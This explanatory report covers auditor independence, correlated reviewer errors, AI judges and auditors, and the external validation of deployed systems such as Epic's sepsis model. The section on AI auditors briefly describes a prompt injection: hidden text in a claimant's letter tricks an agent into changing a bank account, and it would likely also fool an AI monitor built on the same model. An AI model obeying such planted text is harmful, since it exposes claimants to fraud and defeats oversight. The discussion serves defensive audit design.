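A second reviewer can supply the back-check. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) describes a scheme in which two reviewers examine the same client separately. If only one reports a fault, the principal rewards that reviewer and punishes the other. Suppose a clean report is worth £100,000 to the client, who must bribe both reviewers and so can offer each at most £50,000. If the reward and the penalty are each £60,000, the first reviewer's payoffs are as follows.

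| | Second reviewer reports the fault | Second reviewer hides it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer reports the fault | £0 | £60,000 |
| First reviewer hides it | −£10,000 | £50,000 |

Each reviewer earns more by reporting than by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. To save money, the principal can send a second reviewer only some of the time, but must then sometimes tell that reviewer that they are second. A second reviewer who knows that the first took a bribe can claim the reward for exposing it, and so will demand a larger bribe than the client is willing to pay. The scheme fails if the reviewers can talk to each other, and collusion becomes more likely if they meet repeatedly, as the staff of a few specialist AI auditing firms probably would.

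Reviewers who are very easy to influence may not be worth hiring. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find that such an auditor can be useless even when the penalties for fraud are very severe, at least when the principal can't commit to auditing in advance.

Kofman and Lawarrée also assume that both reviewers observe the truth without error. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a payment scheme for committees that vet "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Members earn a reward for voting with the consensus and lose a deposit for a false verdict. If every member overlooks the same fault, they will all still receive the reward.

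### When both reviewers miss the same fault

A second analyst with the same training as the benefits project team might also rely on the reassuring 40% figure and approve the model in good faith.

Let the assessor miss a fault with probability pA and the reviewer with probability pB, and let r be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

pA × pB + r × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

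If each misses 20% of faults, this comes to 4% plus r times 16%.

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the assessor's misses that the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

A less skilled reviewer can catch as many of the assessor's missed faults as a more skilled one if they look for faults in a different way. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of faults, and those misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the assessor's. Another misses 40%, but those misses are unrelated to the assessor's. With either reviewer, 8% of faults are missed by both reviewer and assessor. For the benefits model, a former claims investigator who knows little statistics could therefore be as useful as a second excellent statistician.

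Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. If every pair among n reviewers has correlation r, together they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. Five reviewers at r = 0.5 count as 1.67, a hundred count as 1.98, and no number exceeds 2. AI reviewers can be about as alike as this: Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts nine AI judges from seven model families at 2.18 independent votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026) puts 21 configurations at about 2.6.

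The effective number measures how noisy the reviewers' average is. It doesn't determine how often they all miss the same fault, a limit that Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, acknowledge in their own model. Suppose five reviewers each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. If about 11% of faults are invisible to all of them and each reviewer misses a random tenth of the rest, all five miss 11% of faults, and hiring a sixth won't help. If faults instead range smoothly from easy to hard (following a beta distribution), all five miss only about 6%. In both cases, any two reviewers miss the same 12% of faults, so data on pairs can't distinguish the cases.

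Two reviewers with unrelated blind spots would miss 4% of the faults. If the faults vary gradually in how hard they are to find, it takes nine similar reviewers to do better than that. If reviewers of that kind cannot see some of the faults, no number of them is enough.

The agency can't measure these correlations from ordinary reviews, because nobody records the faults that everyone missed. It could plant known faults in a copy of the system and see which ones each reviewer finds. Using at least three reviewers would help show whether there are some faults that all of them miss.

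### Grading independence on three axes

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three aspects of independence. The scheme applies whether the auditor is a person or another agent.

| Grade | Who controls the reviewer | What the reviewer's tools share with the system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
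| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud host | A provider that invents records before anyone signs them |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the reviewer and can enforce access | No AI components, and no route to the data | Someone who breaks into the secure hardware |

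The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator-appointed auditor gets 0 if it runs the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's account of itself. If a supplier won't disclose which components it uses, the middle grade can't exceed 1.

Some reviewers are hard to grade. The benefits agency's statistician has the same employer as the project team but reports to the board, so the statistician falls between grades 1 and 2 for control. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the EU's notified bodies a 3, but the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, which fits their description of a 2.

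To show what the grades imply, they model a purchasing agent that matches invoices with orders and deliveries. In a conventional internal audit, a second agent from the same model family repeats the matching, using the provider's logs, and a human team reports what it finds. This audit finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, such as a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. It finds none of the faults that leave no trace in those logs, for example because an operator rewrote the logs afterwards.

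The 5.9% is calculated from assumed parameters, not measured in a real audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause common to both agents. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it learns about, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%. Other plausible values for the share of misses with a common cause and for the reporting rate give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model leaves out any testing that the human team does itself, so it would not count the statistician's calculation of the 2.7 ratio.

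### Objections to the weakest-link rule

Taking the lowest grade makes sense when someone wants an undeserved clean report, because they can bribe the auditor, exploit a shared weakness or doctor the logs, and only one of these has to work. But many faults are accidental. Nobody designed the benefits model to burden disabled claimants, and a reviewer with a middling grade for control could still discover that it did.

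The rule can also rank audits in the wrong order. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal team with different tools and secure records finds at least 51.6% of every kind of fault, although its reporting line limits it to grade 1. An outside firm with grade 2 in all three respects finds only 45.8% of the kind it detects least well. This result depends on another assumption, about how well tools from several vendors work together. Under a more cautious assumption, the internal team's minimum falls to 30.6%, below the outside firm's.

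Averaging the grades would be worse than taking the lowest. Across all 64 combinations, the average overstates an audit's worst-case performance 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades predicts performance slightly better than taking the lowest, but a buyer can't see from the product what to fix. The grades also lack a common unit, since nobody has shown that a 2 for control protects as well as a 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades, which is more useful than any single number.

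None of the three grades measures competence. An outsider with top grades who finds 30% of faults and reports them all is less useful than an insider who finds 80% and reports 60% of those, or 48% of all faults. Secure records can also be incomplete. If the agency's export stops halfway, after 50,000 claims, the reviewer can use a digital signature to confirm that nobody has altered the file but may still know nothing about the remaining claims.

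### AI systems as auditors

An AI auditor can check every transaction where a human team would check a sample, so it is an attractive way to audit the agency's address-changing agent. But it may share the agent's weaknesses. If hidden text in a claimant's letter tricks the agent into changing a bank account, the same text will tend to trick an auditor built on the same model. Hiring an outside firm doesn't solve this problem if the firm also uses that model. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, such a firm brings to light only 8.9% of most kinds of fault, even with tamper-evident records. The agency should therefore ask which model an auditing firm's tools run on, as well as who owns the firm.

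Developers can set an AI auditor's incentives directly through training. Agarwal and colleagues trained one agent to write code and another to check it, and kept adjusting the rewards of both as their behaviour changed. This reduced the coding agent's false answers on programming tests by up to 52%. The result comes from a small model working on tasks with checkable answers, and an auditor rewarded for finding faults may still be unable to detect them.

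False alarms are another drawback, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's model omits them. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes of address and gets 100 wrong. An AI auditor that catches 80 of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct changes produces 575 alerts, of which 86% are false. An auditor that flagged every change would catch every error, so the agency needs to know the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

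Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence and suggest faults, but they want the opinion signed by a named person who has the authority to withhold approval. That person shares no software with the agent. But to add information, the person has to repeat some of the important checks, because someone who only signs the AI auditor's summary will miss whatever the auditor missed.

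## What experiments show about reviewers' independence

Researchers have run experiments on whether reviewers report honestly and whether two reviewers miss the same faults. The experiments mostly involved pollution auditors, accountants and computer programs.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Under the usual system, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Among other safeguards, an audit firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant,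 the most common kind, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years, working with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of these for new rules with four parts:

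- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The old-rule auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of these back-checks were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old-rule auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.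 The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the new-rule plants, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

The new-rule plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which rarely imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, on plants only slightly above the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few old-rule plants had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings,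 the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Why the trial can't show which change worked

Every plant under the new rules got all four parts of the package, so the trial measures only their combined effect. Auditors may have become more honest because the plant could no longer replace them, because a back-check might expose them, or because they had a better-paid job to lose. Testing every combination of the four parts would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and the researchers judged their sample too small to test the parts separately. They also expected some parts to fail on their own. For example, a fixed fee from a central pool achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor.

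When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at the new-rule plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else may have changed at those plants that year. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped, because audit firms at old-rule plants reported more accurately if they had recently had one.

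A government that copied only one part of the package would therefore have no good reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports. The full package may still be affordable. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put its cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, although their estimate of the plants' own clean-up costs is incomplete.

### Bias that reviewers don't notice

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their figures were false, but the benefits agency's project team sincerely believed that its 40% figure showed the model was fair. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for this kind of honest bias.

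In the first experiment, 139 auditors from a large US accounting firm read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points. But the only pressure on the participants was a sentence about an imaginary client. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction.

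The researchers also varied the order of the questions. Having auditors work out their own figure before they saw the company's made no significant difference, though it might seem a good way to protect a reviewer's judgement.

The second experiment tested whether paying advisers for accuracy could remove the bias. The 112 participants, mostly young adults, worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They all read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers each gave the experimenters a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' estimate of $14 million. The sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

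Paying for accuracy therefore did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but the experiment could not test this because no group gave private valuations without the bonus. Still, the $7.8 million gap was at least as large as the gap in the advisers' public recommendations, which carried no such bonus. The advisers also underestimated how much their role had swayed them. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

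A third experiment with 112 new participants reproduced the main result, with average valuations of $16.5 million and $11.3 million. The researchers also predicted that advisers with a financial stake in the outcome would be more biased than those on a fixed fee, and that advisers who had got to know their clients would be more biased than those who never met them. Neither difference was significant, though the groups may have been too small for real differences to show. Professionals might also try harder to be accurate than the participants, who were offered only a small bonus and did not risk a lawsuit or the loss of a career.

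Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call "moral seduction". If they are right, fines and bonuses will work better on auditors who lie than on those who believe their own biased judgments. This could explain why pay for accuracy seemed to help in Gujarat but left a large bias in the laboratory. Auditors who have been inventing readings can respond to such pay by taking real ones, but advisers who believe a biased valuation have nothing obvious to correct.

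### Programs that fail together

Two reviewers may miss the same fault even if both are honest. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority's answer. The method's promise depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

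Students at two American universities some 3,000 miles apart wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases, and then the researchers ran all of them on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

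The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder, so that different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already tested. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

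Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment's programming process as casual and its testing as inadequate. They said that a more disciplined project at UCLA had produced very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed independently. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same case. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs could not differ much.

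This is one side's account, but it includes a result that matters more than the argument over methods. A group led by a NASA researcher, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, analysed 20 programs from four universities, written using a method close to UCLA's. The group also found that failures were not independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using the same specification and combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages.

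| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the 200 trial cases | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed in a million cases | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Cases where two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Cases where two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures when three programs vote | About 40 | 131 |

Many of the AI agents made the same geometrical mistake. When asked about the smallest circle that encloses three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the agent system or the programming language did not prevent the mistake.

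Voting still helped in both experiments. With the students' programs, it cut the average from 702 failures to about 40, but if the programs had been independent, it would have cut it to about one. With the AI agents, much of the benefit came from outvoting a single bad program that accounted for 56% of all failures. In 32% of the possible groups of three, at least two programs failed on the same case, so the majority vote was wrong. So a second or third reviewer can be well worth having to catch one person's blunders, while doing much less about the mistakes that everyone tends to make.

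Independence is also very hard to prove when both reviewers are very good. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Suppose two reviewers each miss 1% of faults. If their misses are independent, they will both miss the same fault in one case out of 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate of joint misses is no higher, an agency would have to test them on about 30,000 planted faults without a joint miss.

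### AI models as judges

Developers often use a panel of AI models to judge the output of another model. Kohli estimated that nine such judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. The judges answered 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and an answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but if they were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one.

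Agreement among the judges was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a user without the answers couldn't know which judge was best. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which tested more than 350 language models. On some benchmarks, the models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

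The evidence on mixing suppliers is less consistent. In Kohli's main test, models from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies, and the most similar pair was an Anthropic model and a Google model. *SynthAVE*, which used AI judges to check product labels for online shopping, reports a clearer advantage from mixing. The correlation between errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the panel did better than any single judge. An agency that plans to use several AI reviewers should therefore measure how often they make errors on the same cases in its own kind of work.

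People seem to be more varied judges. Kohli estimates that ten human answers to each question were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But this comparison favours people, because the majority human answer counted as correct even if most people had made the same mistake.

### What carries over to AI risk assessment

None of these experiments involved people reviewing AI risk assessments. The Gujarat result is most relevant to claims that someone else can measure again. If the benefits agency's reviewer reported a ratio of 1.2 between disabled and other honest claimants, a second statistician could use the same pilot data to show that it was 2.7, much as a college could measure a factory chimney again ten days later.

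Many AI risks have no such reading. One reviewer might rate the chance that a new model helps somebody build a weapon at 2 out of 5 and another at 4, with no measurement to settle it. A back-check could still show whether the reviewer ran the reported tests and whether repeating them gives the same results. This would catch an invented result, as it did in Gujarat, but not a reviewer who honestly chose a reassuring test.

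For more common risks, an agency could compare the likelihoods a reviewer estimates with what later happens, but this is slow. Suppose a reviewer gives a 20% chance to each of a series of unrelated risks, and the true chance is 35%. The agency would need to know the outcomes of about 50 of these risks to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, if it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. Managers will also have tried to prevent the risks, so a low number of incidents could mean either that the reviewer was too pessimistic or that the precautions worked.

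The laboratory work suggests that the agency should care about whom a reviewer serves, even when no money is at stake. A reviewer who has spent months helping the project team prepare for launch may find it hard to be neutral on the day of the review. Having that person calculate a figure before seeing the team's takes little effort and may help, but the auditors' experiment gives no reason to rely on it. It would be safer to choose someone who has never advised the team.

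In the programming experiments, programmers who worked separately still made the same mistakes. This is a reason to choose a second reviewer who looks for faults in a different way.

A government could test some of this by planting a serious fault in copies of several AI systems. The project team would choose the reviewer for a random half of the copies, and an outside body would choose for the rest. The government would then count how many reviewers in each group approved the faulty system. If the effect were as large as in Gujarat, with false approvals falling from 29% to about 5%, 38 reviews in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Having the same chance of detecting an effect as small as the one among the accountants, from 29% to 21%, would take about 460 reviews in each group.

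## What outsiders found when they re-tested deployed systems

Until a government runs such a trial, the closest evidence comes from systems already in use. In several cases, a developer stated how accurate its product was and outsiders then measured it. Researchers call this external validation, which means that people who didn't develop a system test it on data that wasn't used to develop it. Few AI products have been externally validated as often as a hospital warning system made by the US company Epic Systems.

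### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to be warned of sepsis before doctors would notice it themselves. In 2018, Epic, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

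Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's records. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

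At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis even though it flagged 18% of all patients, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. In a sample of this size, that is about 830 of about 6,900 flagged hospitalisations.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one, and that each hospital should tune the model before relying on it. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many patients with sepsis. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

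The company added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had apparently counted the same group, but called its size a weakness of the model because it was only 7% of the patients with sepsis. Both descriptions are fair. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183.

### Why the figures differed

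Epic had identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But hospitals bill inconsistently, and clinicians miss some cases. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could be credited with predicting sepsis in a patient whose doctor already suspected it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and ignored scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

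Other tests of the first version support this explanation. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite a study that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Another study they cite found 0.62, which dropped to 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. Epic could therefore have reported its figure honestly, but the figure could still have badly misled a hospital that wanted to find the patients its doctors had overlooked.

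### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patient data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers measured 0.82 to 0.92, so this time their results supported the developer's figure. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

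| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded as too early to score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases meant catching about 42% of all cases.

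Epic's new figures are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021. The earlier study covered patients admitted to hospital, while the newer one also included people whom the emergency department sent home. These people rarely have sepsis and are easy to rank low. At Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, Dutta and colleagues found that the new version had an AUC of 0.89 across all visits, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Wong and colleagues made a better comparison by running both versions on the same patients. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site.

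Dutta and colleagues also tested how much the definition of sepsis matters by applying three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits and scores.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The spread of 0.09 is wider than the range Epic had reported for its first version. A developer could choose the definition that gives the best result without changing any records.

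The result also depends on whether the tester counts patients or predictions. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies use only one score per patient, usually the highest. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, both ways. When they counted predictions instead of patients, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for every correct one rose from about six to about 24.

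The gap was smaller elsewhere. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours when they scored individual predictions. Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, and its researchers used a harder test that compared patients at the same hour of their stay. But the burden on staff was similar, since the four health systems would have needed to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case within 12 hours.

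Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period such as eight hours, while noting that this can't make the alerts more accurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later correct alert. A hospital should therefore re-test the model with its own alert settings as well as its own patients.

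### When the deployer is the independent party

The people who exposed the first model's weakness worked at a Michigan hospital that used it. But the claim they tested was Epic's, and the hospital didn't profit from Epic's sales. The hospital also had the patient records, which an outsider would have struggled to get.

Whether a reviewer is independent therefore depends on whose claim is under review. If the benefits agency had bought its ranking model, its staff could independently test the vendor's accuracy figure. Someone else would still have to challenge the agency's own choices, such as stopping payments during investigations.

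Local retraining complicates this. Mass General Brigham trained its copy of the new model on about 250,000 of its own visits, and all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues also adapted theirs. The researchers tested the models on later patients, which is sound practice, but each hospital was partly judging its own work. A hospital could ask another hospital to repeat the analysis.

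Alerts from a live model may also prompt doctors to order antibiotics and laboratory cultures. Those orders count towards the research definition of sepsis, so the model can look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model's launch. Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided the problem by running the model without showing its scores to clinicians.

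### Licence plates and AI-written text

Flock Safety's roadside cameras read licence plates and alert police when one matches a list of vehicles linked to crime. The police department in Roseville, California, analysed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 about vehicles flagged as stolen or used in a felony. It found that the software had misread the plate in 71% of them, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026), which draws on records that Business Insider obtained. Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of plate characters correctly in optimal conditions.

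Both figures could be correct. Flock's covers every plate that passes a camera, while the department's covers only alerts, and a misread plate can trigger an alert by matching one on the list. Suppose the cameras scan a million plates, including 170 on the list, and read 96% of whole plates correctly. They would recognise about 163 of the listed vehicles. If 1% of the 40,000 misread plates happened to match a listed one, there would also be 400 false alerts, so 71% of all alerts would be wrong. Accuracy is also higher when measured per character than per plate. If each character independently has a 96% chance of being read correctly, a seven-character plate has only a 75% chance.

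Flock called the 71% figure a "mischaracterization" because it leaves out ordinary scans, as Dellinger (2026) reports in *Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time*. But an officer deciding whether to stop a car needs to know how often alerts are wrong. The company also blamed older hardware and cameras mounted higher and farther away than it recommends. This is a reasonable point, and it means the department was partly testing its own installation. Flock says performance has since improved, but the department disputes this.

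Roseville says it has made no stops or arrests because of a misread plate, and it requires officers to check each plate themselves. The department's analysis covered only alerts, so it can't show how many wanted vehicles the cameras missed.

Advertised and independently measured accuracy can differ because the test data differ. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Workado had told customers that it developed the tool using blog posts and Wikipedia entries, among other material. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. If so, the tool might have been 98% accurate on student essays, but Workado was selling it to people who wanted to check ordinary web pages. The FTC's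 final order requires Workado to stop advertising the accuracy of such products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence".

### Recalls and missing clinical tests

Accuracy studies cover one product at a time, but researchers have also compared hundreds of AI medical devices, using recalls as a sign that something went wrong. Nearly all such devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require manufacturers to run new tests on people.

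*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

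In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between recalls and the lack of a clinical study. Among 903 devices, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other device characteristics, the researchers estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. Hardware may explain part of the difference, because manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of standalone software.

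Neither result shows that independent testing prevents recalls. A manufacturer's own study counted as clinical evidence, so the researchers were comparing devices that somebody had reportedly tested with devices that had no test on record. The studies may also have been poor or poorly described. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which supplied the data for the 903 devices, reports that only four of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study came with details of the study's design.

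Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a company that monitors its product closely will find more faults to correct than one that doesn't. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but their devices may also be more widely used, which gives faults more chances to appear.

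### Standing test programmes

Nobody can use these cases to estimate how often developers' figures are wrong. Journals and newspapers prefer surprising failures to products that work as advertised, and a city whose plate readers performed well would probably not have made the news. Many contracts prevent customers from testing a product thoroughly or publishing what they find. The hospitals that published results were mostly large systems with their own researchers, and many other hospitals never test locally.

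A standing test programme avoids some of this selection because it tests every product that developers submit. NIST has run one for face recognition for years. Developers can submit an algorithm when they are ready, and NIST runs it on very large sets of photographs. NIST's rules for the main tracks limit each developer to one submission every four months, which makes it harder to improve a score by trial and error.

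A one-off audit covers one version of one product, and its results may be out of date after the next release. Developers can return to NIST's programme with each new version. In January 2026, the latest version of an Entrust algorithm ranked 178th at matching border photographs with visa photographs, up from 289th for its predecessor, as Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports. NIST's next report, in March, added two newcomers and new algorithms from half a dozen returning developers, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

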